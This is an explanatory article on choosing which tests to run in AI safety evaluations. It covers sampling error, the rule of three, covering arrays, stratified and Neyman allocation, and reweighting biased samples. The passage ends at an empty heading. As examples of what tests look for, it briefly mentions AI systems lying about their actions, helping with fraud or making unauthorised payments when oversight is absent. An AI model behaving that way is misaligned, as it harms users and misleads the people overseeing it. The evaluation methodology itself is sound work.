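# Choosing which tests to run on an AI system when there are too many to run them all

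## Why most possible tests are never run

An evaluation of an AI system is a set of tests. In each test, an evaluator gives the system a prompt (a piece of text to respond to) or a longer scenario, such as a simulated office with email and files to work on, and records whether it shows some unwanted behaviour, like helping with a fraud or lying about what it has done. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, and regulators and customers rely on the results. Evaluators can think of far more tests than they can run, so they run a small selection and infer from it how the system would behave in the rest. Choosing that selection well is the problem of test selection. Software engineers and medical statisticians faced versions of this problem long before language models existed, and some of their tools can be used unchanged.

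### The size of the problem

Suppose an evaluator describes each scenario by ten features, such as the subject of the request, the user's stated purpose, the language and the tone, and each feature has five possible values. There are then 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, distinct scenarios. At five seconds per test, one machine working around the clock would need about 565 days to run them all. This count leaves out the length of the conversation, the randomness in the system's output, and the wording, which could vary in thousands of ways within any one scenario.

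Real projects quickly reach numbers like these. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) describes a testing tool from engineers at BMW and the Technical University of Munich. The paper calculates that eight features with five values each give more than 390,000 combinations, which would take over 20 days of continuous testing. The engineers used 13 features to describe requests to an in-car navigation assistant, which gave 11,664,000 combinations. One run of the tool covered 1,000 tests, fewer than one combination in 11,000.

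AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with software tools, have too many possible courses of action to test them all. An agent that picks one of ten actions at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible courses of action from a single starting point. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes this rapid growth with task length but says the deeper difficulty is that, for many courses of action, nobody has specified in advance what would count as correct. Choosing tests cleverly does not solve this problem, because it assumes a grader who can tell a failure from a success.

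### Universe, target distribution and pool

The test universe is the set of all prompts or scenarios anyone could give the system. In real use, some of these occur thousands of times an hour and others never occur. The target distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs in the use the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about. Choosing a different target distribution changes the question being asked, and can change the answer. For example, ordinary customers and determined fraudsters send different requests, so the same model can look safe when the target distribution represents customers and dangerous when it represents fraudsters.

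The failure rate is the share of inputs, weighted by the target distribution, on which the tested model shows the unwanted behaviour. Because of the weighting, if a model fails on half the prompts of a type that makes up one request in 1,000, and never fails otherwise, its failure rate is 0.05%, no matter how many prompts of that type an evaluator can write.

Nobody can list every possible test, so evaluators select from a pool, a finite list of candidate tests. The pool may be a benchmark (a fixed, usually published set of test items), a log of past conversations or a file of machine-written scenarios. The budget is the number of tests the evaluator can run or label. Labelling often takes more resources than running the tests, because a person or a second model has to read each output.

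Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give an unusually clear example from OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their target distribution was the traffic a new ChatGPT model would receive after release. Their pool consisted of recent ChatGPT conversations, about 1.3 million across four releases. They picked user messages at random, deleted the old model's reply, had the new model answer and graded the answer. Even this pool doesn't cover the whole universe, since it omits business accounts and chats with attached files, among other things.

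An evaluator also has to decide whether the conclusion covers only the questions in the pool or similar questions as well. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the listed questions, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the broader universe of similar questions. An evaluator who cares only about the listed questions can run them all, and then the choice of questions adds no error. For generalized accuracy, the list is a sample, so the error bars are wider. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

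### Four things an evaluator may want to know

A developer who wants to estimate an average failure rate needs a set of tests that matches the target distribution or differs from it in a known way.

Estimating the probability of a rare failure is formally the same task, but the tiny probability makes it a very different problem in practice. Nearly every test in a representative sample passes and so adds almost no information. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that its method is limited to behaviours that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, there is a 90% chance that a random sample of a million won't contain it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares typical evaluations of hundreds or thousands of queries with the billions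 of queries a day that occur in use.

An engineer who wants an example to fix, or a critic who wants to refute the claim that a model never does a certain thing, may need only one failure. They can look wherever failures seem likely, even if the tests are not typical. Random selection works poorly for them because 1,000 random tests have less than a one-in-ten chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10,000 inputs. But a directed search doesn't measure how often the model fails, so it is a mistake to report the number of failures it finds as a failure rate.

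Ranking models depends on the differences between them, so a test that every model passes doesn't help. Ranking can also require much more data than showing that one model's failure rate is below a given limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 tests without a failure are enough to argue, at the usual 95% standard, that a model's failure rate is below 1%. An evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 0.5% and 1%. Published rankings often have too little data to support them. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such comparisons, re-analysed one public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

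### Uniform random sampling

The simplest way to select tests is to give every item in the pool the same chance of being chosen. The evaluator numbers the items, has a computer draw n numbers at random, runs those tests, counts the failures k and reports the failure rate k/n. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, extends this reasoning to benchmarks by treating their questions as a random draw from a larger, unseen population.

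A second draw would select a different set of tests and usually give a different estimate. Bias is the difference between the average of such estimates, over many repeated draws, and the true value. Variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their average. Under uniform random sampling, every test is equally likely to be drawn, so the errors cancel on average and k/n, the fraction of sampled tests that fail, is an unbiased estimator of the pool's failure rate. This holds even if the evaluator has no theory of where the model fails, though any single estimate can still be far from the true rate.

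The size of a typical miss follows from a short calculation. Score each test 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. If the failure rate is p, one score has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent scores has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model has a failure rate of 3.9% and the budget allows 200 tests, the standard error of the estimated rate is √(0.039 × 0.961/200) = 0.0137, or about 1.4 percentage points. A selection of 200 tests contains 7.8 failures on average, but one evaluator may well count five and report 2.5% while another counts eleven and reports 5.5%, even if neither makes a mistake. Roughly 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, which here means between 1.2% and 6.6%. In practice, the evaluator does not know the true rate and uses the estimate in the formula instead.

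The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tests, so halving it takes four times as many. Reducing it to 0.7 points takes 800 tests, and reducing it to 0.1 points takes about 37,500. The size of the pool hardly matters. Two hundred random tests from a pool of ten million are practically as informative as 200 from a pool of ten thousand, which is why sampling from an enormous pool can work. Rare failures require far more tests to measure precisely. When the failure rate p is small, the standard error as a fraction of p is about 1/√(np), where n is the number of tests, so an evaluator who wants a standard error of one tenth of p needs enough tests to expect 100 failures. At one failure per 100,000 inputs, this takes ten million tests.

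All of this assumes that tests are independent, but benchmarks often contain groups of related tests. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error was about three times as large as the simple formula gives. Kaur applies the usual correction, which divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a group and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 200 prompts provide about as much information as 105 independent ones.

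### When every test passes

If the evaluator counts no failures, the estimate is zero and the formula returns a standard error of zero, as though the matter were certain. A better approach is to look for the failure rate at which a clean run would be surprising. With a true rate p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

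upper 95% limit ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators also require it for side effects that no patient in a trial has shown.

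If 1,000 random tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is still about 0.3%. The expected number of failures in use is the number of uses times the failure rate, a calculation that *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies to deployed language models. A rate of 0.3% would mean about 3,000 failures in a million uses. A million is small compared with the 2.5 billion or so messages that ChatGPT users sent each day by mid-2025, as reported in United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The 1,000 tests cannot show whether the true rate is close to the limit, far below it, or zero.

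Kaur applied this to safety benchmarks of 250 to 2,100 items. The table shows the chance that a model with a given true failure rate passes every test, and the number of tests needed to bring that chance below 5%.

| True failure rate | 250 tests | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 2,995 |
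| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 299,572 |

Kaur uses these figures both to defend and to criticise benchmarks. Passing 520 tests without a failure is strong evidence that a model does not have a flaw that appears once in 100 inputs, but almost no evidence against a flaw that appears once in 10,000, because a model with that flaw would still pass all 520 tests 19 times out of 20.

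### The same prompt, a different answer

Language models normally choose their words with an element of chance, so a prompt that gets a refusal this time may get compliance the next. Two things therefore vary in every evaluation: which inputs the evaluator happened to select, and which output the model happened to produce. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them data noise and prediction noise. Give each prompt its own failure probability x, and write σ² for the variance of the outcome when the model answers that one prompt again and again. Then

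variance of the estimate = (variance of x across prompts + average σ²)/n

Two models can have the same 3.9% failure rate in different ways. One might always fail on 3.9% of prompts and never on the rest, while the other fails 3.9% of the time on every prompt. With one output per prompt, both have the standard error of 1.4 points calculated above, because that formula covers chance in both the choice of prompts and the sampling of outputs. All of the variance comes from the choice of prompts for the first model and from the outputs for the second.

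Answering each prompt K times divides the average σ² by K but doesn't change the other term. In one of Miller's examples, where the prompts' pass rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a second answer per prompt cuts the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. If a new prompt uses no more of the budget than a repeat, adding prompts is the better way to estimate an average. In the same example, answering 100 prompts twice gives a third more variance than answering 200 prompts once.

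Repeats are worth running when prompts are scarce, or when the evaluator wants a verdict on each prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single responses from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with the majority verdict over 20 responses to the same prompt under varied random settings. The single response differed from the majority verdict for about 7.5% of prompts. Repeats also complicate reporting. Anthropic's published test of its Claude 2 model, which Kaur examines, used 328 prompts with five responses each and flagged four prompts, or 1.2%. Readers can't use the published numbers to work out the share of bad responses, which is what users would encounter.

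An evaluator who wants to rank two models can remove much of the noise by giving both the same questions and analysing the differences question by question, since questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, a gap has to reach 11 points to be significant if the analyst treats the two scores as unrelated. With the same 164 problems, pairing the questions lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

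To improve on uniform random selection, a method has to lower the variance for the same budget or find failures that a random draw would miss. It also has to avoid distorting the conclusion. Suppose the model with the 3.9% failure rate fails on 30% of one risky type of prompt, which makes up a tenth of real use, and on 1% of everything else. An evaluator who uses half of the 200 tests on the risky type can expect about 31 failures, instead of about eight from a uniform random sample. That gives anyone who wants to study or fix the failures far more to work with, but the raw failure rate is 15.5%, four times the true one. To correct it, the evaluator has to know how heavily the selection favoured the risky prompts and how common they are in real use.

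## Choosing tests by design before seeing any result

An evaluator who can describe how inputs differ can choose tests deliberately instead of at random. Statisticians use "design" to mean a list of tests fixed before any results come in. A design can spread a small number of tests evenly across the kinds of input that matter. The tests can all run at once, and nobody can use early results to steer the selection towards the outcome they want.

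Most designs start by describing each scenario with factors, each of which takes one of a few values, called levels. Suppose a company wants to know when an AI agent that handles office requests will make a payment it shouldn't. The evaluator might choose five factors with four levels each:

| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's role | customer | employee | manager | administrator |
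| Stakes | trivial | small sum | large sum | someone's safety |
| Most powerful tool | search | email | file editing | payments |
| Language | English | Spanish | Mandarin | Swahili |
| Oversight | approval of each step | review afterwards | automatic monitor | none |

These give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. To run one of them, a person or a language model writes a scenario that fits the description.

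### Factorial designs

A full factorial design tests every combination. Cutting each of the five factors to two levels leaves 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The main effect of a factor is the failure rate at one level minus the failure rate at the other, averaged over all settings of the other factors. Every test helps to measure all five main effects, because each factor splits the 32 tests into two groups of 16, such as 16 in English and 16 in Spanish. An evaluator who changed one factor at a time from a common baseline would need 16 tests at the baseline and 16 for each of the five changes, or 96 in total, to compare groups of the same size.

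Changing one factor at a time also misses interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. *Imperative Interference* (Mason, 2026) tested how well four models followed a coding assistant's instructions in four languages. One instruction restricted which tools the assistant could use while saving code changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1.00 on it in English and 0.00 in Mandarin, while Gemini Flash 2.0 scored 0.00 in English and 1.00 in Mandarin. Across these two models and two languages, each model and each language averages 0.5, so both main effects are zero even though the combination of model and language completely determines the score.

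Testing every combination is practical when there are few factors. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) crossed three ways of organising a group of AI agents with two alignment settings, and ran the main discussion task 25 times for each of the six combinations. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) ran each of the 144 combinations of its six factors once. With only one run per combination, an analyst can't tell the most complicated interactions between factors from chance variation in the agent's behaviour.

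A fractional factorial design tests a carefully chosen part of the full set. Code the two levels of each factor as −1 and +1, and keep only the 16 combinations whose five codes multiply to +1. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) used this rule to study five optional ingredients in the training of small language models. The price shows up in the algebra. In every combination that remains,

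x₁ = x₂x₃x₄x₅ and x₁x₂ = x₃x₄x₅

so the data can't separate the main effect of factor 1 from the four-way interaction of the others, or the interaction of factors 1 and 2 from the three-way interaction of factors 3, 4 and 5. Statisticians call such pairs of effects aliased. The five main effects and ten pairwise interactions remain separate from one another, which is enough if the more complicated interactions are small. If they are large, two real effects with opposite signs can cancel, and the analyst will find nothing.

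The smaller the fraction of combinations tested, the fewer effects can be estimated separately. *Orthogonal Arrays* (2025) gives the example of seven two-level factors in 16 runs. Seven factors have 7 main effects and 21 pairwise interactions, but 16 results can determine only 15 effects besides the overall average, so some pairwise interactions have to share an estimate.

A fraction reduces the number of combinations, but it doesn't make each test more informative. *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (2026) cites the classical result that, for a fixed number of tests with equally noisy outcomes, a fraction and the full design are equally precise. The paper also provides a way to check whether the aliased effects are zero, which requires the full design. Someone who can run 32 prompts is therefore usually better off running all 32 combinations once than running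 half of them twice. Fractions make more sense when each combination is expensive to set up, such as when each one requires training a new model.

### Covering every pair of values

An evaluator who wants to find failures, rather than measure each factor's effect, can use a less demanding design called a covering array. A covering array of strength t is a list of tests in which every combination of values of any t factors appears at least once. Engineers call testing with such a list combinatorial or t-way testing, or pairwise testing when t is 2.

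For the office agent, 16 tests can cover every pair of values. Each cell in the grid below is one test. The row gives the user's role, the column gives the stakes, and the three digits give the levels of tool, language and oversight.

| | Stakes 1 | Stakes 2 | Stakes 3 | Stakes 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role 1 | 1 1 1 | 2 3 4 | 3 4 2 | 4 2 3 |
| Role 2 | 2 2 2 | 1 4 3 | 4 3 1 | 3 1 4 |
| Role 3 | 3 3 3 | 4 1 2 | 1 2 4 | 2 4 1 |
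| Role 4 | 4 4 4 | 3 2 1 | 2 1 3 | 1 3 2 |

Five factors form ten pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so there are 160 combinations to cover. Each test covers ten, so covering them all takes at least 16 tests. This grid does it in exactly 16, with no combination repeated. A covering array in which every combination appears equally often is called an orthogonal array.

The 16 tests cover only a quarter of the possible triples of values. There are ten ways to choose three factors and 64 combinations of values for each, which makes 640 triples, and the tests contain 160 of them. Suppose the agent misuses the payment tool only when a manager asks and there is no oversight. The only test in the grid with payments and no oversight is in the bottom left corner, and its user is an administrator, so the agent would pass all 16 tests. An orthogonal array of 64 tests contains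 every triple exactly once, including this one.

Randomly selected tests also cover many combinations, so the gain from a covering array is smaller than its guarantee suggests. The next table gives the chance that at least one test contains the combination that triggers a failure. For the designed tests, this is the chance when the evaluator assigns the level numbers at random.

| Values needed to trigger the failure | 16 designed | 16 random | 64 designed | 64 random |
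|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Two | 100% | 64% | 100% | 98% |
| Three | 25% | 22% | 100% | 64% |
| Four | 6% | 6% | 25% | 22% |

The array's advantage over random tests is greatest for failures that need exactly as many values as the array covers. Random tests catch most failures that need fewer values, and the array is little better than random tests at catching those that need more. Even a test that contains the necessary combination of values can miss the failure, because the agent's behaviour varies from run to run.

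Random selection performs worst when the evaluator needs to be certain that nothing is missing. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide published by NIST, reports that 151 designed tests cover every triple for ten factors with four levels each, while random generation takes more than 900. According to the guide, the number of designed tests grows in proportion to vᵗ log n, where n is the number of factors, v is the number of levels per factor, and t is the number of factors in each combination to be covered. Adding factors therefore requires few extra tests, but going from pairs to triples multiplies the number of tests by roughly v.

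### How many factors it takes to cause a failure

The right strength depends on how many factors usually combine to cause a failure. In evidence Kuhn and colleagues compiled from ordinary software, single values or pairs accounted for 97% of failures in medical devices and 93% in a NASA database, but only 76% in a web browser, 70% in a web server and 62% in network security software. Adding triples raised the range to 87–99%, and no failure in these systems needed more than six factors. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore recommends covering all 4-way to 6-way combinations, but warns that even this can't guarantee finding every defect. For the office agent, 4-way coverage would take at least 256 tests, and 5-way coverage would take all 1,024.

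These figures may not carry over to language models. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that failures are simple because program code is simple. In a sample of aircraft software, 94% of the branching conditions depended on one or two variables. A language model contains no such list of conditions. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, an earlier paper by Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, limited its conclusion to software whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events, but an agent's behaviour at step 20 of a task may well depend on the previous 19 steps.

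The best direct evidence comes from models that answer questions about photographs. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) damaged the photographs in five ways, such as blurring, and the written questions in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths, giving 400 combinations for each of 1,500 questions. One model still gave the correct answer, "Black", when either the photograph was blurred or the question contained misread characters, but answered "Brown" with both. Of the questions they answered correctly under every separate change, three of the four models got 21–29% wrong under at least one combination, and the fourth, BLIP-2, got 61% wrong.

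Wan and Wang then compared ways of finding these vulnerable questions with 25 tests each. Uniform random sampling found 40–46% of them, depending on the model, and pairwise covering arrays found 51–57%. Because stronger damage causes more failures, starting with the strongest damage found 61–68%, more than the best of the 64 arrays they tried. However, for the two Qwen models, 11–14% of the questions that passed all 25 tests at maximum strength failed under some milder combination. All four models have at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones.

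The guarantee depends heavily on how the factors are defined. In the same experiment, Wan and Wang treated the type and strength of damage as separate factors, so 25 tests could cover every pair. If they had treated the 20 damaged versions of a photograph as levels of one factor and the 20 damaged versions of a question as levels of another, covering every pair would have required all 400 conditions.

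Results for harmful prompts are less encouraging. Sorokin and colleagues tested six models with such prompts, described by eight features that gave 5,600 possible combinations. A design based on 4-way combinations found about as many failures as random selection, and the failures were no more varied. When the researchers grouped similar failures from all their methods, the 4-way design had found failures in 88–96% of the groups and random selection in 89–96%. Random selection probably did as well because failures were common and didn't depend on rare combinations.

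Covering arrays can also help explain behaviour. Mason took 22 instructions that could be removed from a coding assistant's system prompt, the text that tells it how to behave. Keeping or removing each one gives 4,194,304 possible prompts, but a strength-2 array was enough to study pairs of instructions. Removing a pair lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's average obedience, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.116 when the prompt was in English but raised it by 0.010 in Spanish, which suggests that the translated instructions were interfering with each other. All the study's experiments together cost $69.

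### Inputs without neat factors

A Latin hypercube spreads tests evenly over several continuous quantities at once, such as a customer's age and the length of a document. *Age Group Sensitivity Analysis of Epidemic Models* (2025) describes the procedure, which dates from 1979. To choose S tests, the tester divides the range of each quantity into S intervals that are equally likely under its distribution, then shuffles each quantity's list of intervals separately. The first test combines the first interval from each list, the second test combines the second from each, and so on. The tester then draws a random value within each interval.

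Suppose a model fails on the longest 30% of documents, whatever their other properties. Ten tests from a Latin hypercube will always include three failures, while ten random tests will include three on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Latin hypercube sampling removes the error that comes from each quantity on its own, but not the error from interactions between quantities. For example, if the model instead fails when exactly one of two quantities is above its median, a Latin hypercube is no more precise than random sampling.

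*One Size Fits None* (2026) used this method to invent clients for a test of AI investment advice. The correlations between age, income and savings were all below 0.07, so the analysts could work out which of them influenced the advice. Among real clients, older people usually have more savings, so an average over the invented clients doesn't estimate the average over real ones.

Free text has no obvious scale, so an evaluator can use an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Each prompt becomes a point in space, and the distance between two points measures how different the prompts are. Farthest-first selection starts with the point farthest from the average of the pool, then repeatedly adds the point that is farthest from its nearest selected point. Alternatively, the evaluator can use a clustering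 method such as k-means to divide the pool into k groups of nearby points, then select the point closest to the centre of each group.

For example, four prompts lie on a line at positions 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the budget allows two tests. Farthest-first starts with the prompt farthest from the average of 4, so it selects 10 and then 1. K-means forms the groups {1, 2, 3} and {10} and selects 2 and 10. Farthest-first picks extremes, which is useful for finding unusual failures, while k-means picks a typical member of each group. Both methods use half of the tests on the isolated prompt, which is only a quarter of the pool, so a plain average of the results would overweight it.

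*Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (Gusev and Zaytsev, 2026) tests whether such methods beat random selection. Gusev and Zaytsev selected whole datasets rather than single prompts, and checked how well a ranking of models on 2 to 20 datasets matched the ranking on all of them. For 112 datasets of time series, such as sensor readings, a model's rank was off by about 1.7 places on average with random subsets and 1.4 with farthest-first. For 57 language tasks, the error fell from 1.5 places to 1.2. For 30 datasets from recommender systems, which suggest products or films, the error fell only from 0.53 to 0.50, and random subsets had a slightly higher correlation with the full ranking. These comparisons somewhat favour the designed subsets, because Gusev and Zaytsev report each method with the dataset description that worked best for it.

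They attribute the difference to the quality of those descriptions, and a simulation supports this explanation. Farthest-first cut the ranking error by 47% when distances between artificial datasets closely reflected how models would rank on them, but by only 6% when noise hid most of that information. Mathematical guarantees are little help here. Gusev and Zaytsev prove that after t selections, every item is within 2Δ/(t^(1/p) − 1) of a selected one, where Δ is the greatest distance between any two items and p is the number of dimensions. The embedding they used for language tasks has 768 dimensions, so the limit after 20 selections is about 500Δ, which is uninformative because no two items are more than Δ apart.

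### Tests that pin down an assumed model

In optimal design, the evaluator starts with an equation they believe describes the results, then picks the tests that would best determine its unknown coefficients. The most common version, D-optimality, maximises the determinant of XᵀX, where each row of the table X describes one test. For a linear equation, this makes the joint uncertainty about the coefficients as small as possible. Suppose the failure rate rises or falls in a straight line as requests go from 0 (plainly innocent) to 1 (plainly criminal). With four tests, putting two at each end gives a determinant of 4, while spacing them evenly gives 2.2, so D-optimality favours the ends. But if the model handles both extremes well and fails on ambiguous requests in the middle, these tests will miss the failures. More complicated equations protect against this but require more tests. *Retrieval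 Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) planned 242 D-optimal configurations of a system that looks up documents before answering, in order to estimate 28 pairwise interactions, but completed only 167 because of rate limits and database problems. In Gusev and Zaytsev's comparison on language tasks, D-optimality did slightly worse than random selection.

### Unlisted causes and uneven use

A design varies only the factors its author thought of, and other things may change along with them. When Mason switched a system prompt from English to Spanish, Claude Haiku 4.5's score on one instruction dropped from 1.00 to 0.22. The instruction told the assistant to use a tool called Explore, and the translation had turned the name into an ordinary verb. On another instruction, the score doubled in Mandarin because the translator had put a word in bold. Someone who looked only at the design would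 attribute both changes to language. Testing several versions of each scenario, written by different people or models, makes such accidents easier to notice. Choosing tests by embedding can also miss the cause of a failure. Embeddings mostly group prompts by subject, so prompts that trigger a failure through a missing approval or a misspelling may be scattered across the embedding space.

Tests can also fail to match their description. Sorokin and colleagues used a language model to turn combinations of features into requests for an in-car assistant, and two experts judged 93.5% of a sample to be valid. In the 16-test grid, one invalid scenario leaves ten pairs untested, because no other test covers them. Some combinations make no sense, such as a request for a hospital that serves Italian food, and an evaluator who removes them may need extra tests to cover the remaining pairs.

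The share of tests that fail can differ greatly from the failure rate in use. If the office agent misbehaves only when there is no oversight, four of the 16 tests fail, even if only one real request in 200 has no oversight. In this simple case, the evaluator could correct the figure by weighting the results by how common each kind of request is. In general, though, the 16 tests leave out 1,008 of the 1,024 combinations, and the evaluator has to make assumptions about those, such as that no interaction of three or more factors matters. Real use can also be concentrated on very few combinations. If half of all requests share a single combination, and the evaluator assigned the level numbers without regard to use, the grid has only a one-in-64 chance of including it.

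## Dividing the tests into groups and sampling some more heavily

In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the pool of tests into non-overlapping groups, called strata, decides how many tests to run from each, and picks that many at random. The evaluator can test some groups more heavily than others, and because the selection within each group is random, the results can still support an estimate of the failure rate without assumptions about untested combinations.

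The model in the earlier example fails on 30% of risky prompts and 1% of ordinary ones, or 3.9% overall, and the budget is again 200 tests. The pool of 10,000 prompts has the same mix as real use, with 9,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 risky ones.

### Giving each group its share

A uniform random sample of 200 contains 20 risky prompts on average, but it can easily contain 16 or 24. Most failures come from risky prompts, so the estimate rises and falls with that number. Proportional allocation removes this variation by giving each stratum the same share of the tests as it has of the pool, which here means 180 ordinary prompts and 20 risky ones.

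To work out the gain, write Wₕ for the share of the pool in stratum h, pₕ for its failure rate, nₕ for the number of tests it gets, and σₕ = √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)) for the standard deviation of a single result. The estimate weights each stratum's observed failure rate by its share of the pool:

estimate = Σ Wₕ × (failures in stratum h)/nₕ

Each observed rate is right on average, so the weighted sum is too. An observed rate has variance σₕ²/nₕ, multiplying it by Wₕ multiplies the variance by Wₕ², and the draws in different strata are independent, so their variances add up:

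variance = Σ Wₕ²σₕ²/nₕ

(Drawing without replacement shrinks each term by the fraction of the stratum tested. That is a tenth or less in this example, and the figures below ignore it.)

Under proportional allocation, nₕ = nWₕ, and the variance simplifies to Σ Wₕσₕ²/n. In the example, the variance is (0.9 × 0.0099 + 0.1 × 0.21)/200, which gives a standard error of 1.22 percentage points, compared with 1.37 for uniform random sampling.

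*Neyman Allocation vs Proportional Allocation* (Zuev, 2013), a set of university lecture slides, gives the exact difference between the two variances as Σ Wₕ(pₕ − p)²/n, where p is the overall rate. This can't be negative, so proportional allocation is never worse in a large pool, but it helps only if the strata have different failure rates. *Stratified Sampling Examples* (Junker, 2012) illustrates this with three urns of coloured balls. Stratifying cuts the variance by 38% when the urns are 10%, 50% and 90% yellow, but brings no gain when they are 10%, 20% and 30% yellow.

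### Neyman allocation

Proportional allocation ignores how much the results vary within each group. Nearly every ordinary prompt passes, so another one adds little information, while the result of a risky prompt is much harder to predict. Adding one test to a stratum lowers the variance by

Wₕ²σₕ²/(nₕ(nₕ + 1))

Starting from 180 ordinary and 20 risky prompts, one more risky prompt reduces the variance about 20 times as much as one more ordinary prompt. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, show that always giving the next test to the stratum with the largest reduction leads to the best possible allocation. The process balances when Wₕσₕ/nₕ is about the same everywhere, which means that

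nₕ = n × Wₕσₕ / Σ Wₖσₖ

where the sum runs over all strata. The number of tests in a stratum is therefore proportional to its size times its standard deviation. This is Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934.

In the example, Wₕσₕ is 0.9 × 0.0995 = 0.0895 for ordinary prompts and 0.1 × 0.458 = 0.0458 for risky ones, so about 132 of the 200 tests go to ordinary prompts and about 68 to risky ones. The standard error falls to 0.96 points. Uniform random sampling would need about 409 tests to reach the same standard error.

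| Selection | Ordinary prompts | Risky prompts | Expected failures | Unweighted failure rate | Standard error after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | about 180 | about 20 | 7.8 | 3.9% | 1.37 points |
| Proportional | 180 | 20 | 7.8 | 3.9% | 1.22 points |
| Neyman | 132 | 68 | 21.7 | 10.9% | 0.96 points |
| Half and half | 100 | 100 | 31.0 | 15.5% | 1.01 points |

The last row shows that the allocation doesn't have to be exact. Splitting the tests evenly gives the risky group almost 50% more tests than the optimum, but reduces precision by only 0.05 points.

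Zuev points out that a survey measuring several things usually has no single allocation that is best for all of them. An evaluator who checks the same outputs for fraud, dangerous medical advice and leaked passwords has the same problem. Neyman allocation may also leave few tests for a small group that matters in its own right, such as users of a minority language. Morikawa and colleagues recommend combining Neyman allocation with a minimum number of tests for each group.

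### Undoing the distortion

An evaluator who runs the Neyman sample and divides total failures by total tests will report a failure rate of about 10.9%, nearly three times the true rate. The estimate is too high because risky prompts make up 34% of the sample but only 10% of the pool, even though every test is valid and the selection within each group is random. Running more tests in the same proportions would narrow the margin of error without bringing the estimate closer to the true rate.

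The cure is to divide each result by the chance that its item had of being selected. Write yᵢ for the result of item i (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass), πᵢ for its selection chance and N for the size of the pool. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator is

estimate = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

where the sum runs over the selected items. Over many repeated selections, item i appears in a fraction πᵢ of them and contributes yᵢ/πᵢ each time, so its average contribution is πᵢ × yᵢ/πᵢ = yᵢ. Adding up all N items and dividing by N gives the pool's true failure rate. For stratified samples, this is the same calculation as the weighted average above.

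In the example, an ordinary prompt has a 132/9,000 chance of being selected, so each ordinary failure counts for 68.2 prompts in the pool. A risky prompt has a 68/1,000 chance, so each risky failure counts for 14.7. Suppose a sample contains 1 ordinary failure and 20 risky ones. The unweighted failure rate is 21/200, or 10.5%. The weighted total is 1 × 68.2 + 20 × 14.7 = 362 failures, which is 3.6% of the 10,000 prompts in the pool.

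Weighting works for any selection chances, as long as the evaluator knows them and none is zero. If someone picks prompts because they look interesting, the selection chances are unknown, so the weights can't be calculated. If the evaluator leaves out ordinary prompts, no weighting can account for failures on them.

The weights also have to match the target distribution. If risky prompts make up 10% of the pool but only 2% of real use, the evaluator should use the shares 0.98 and 0.02, which give a failure rate of 1.6%. Weighting by the pool's shares would give 3.9%, which is the failure rate for the pool, not for real use.

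### When the standard deviations are unknown

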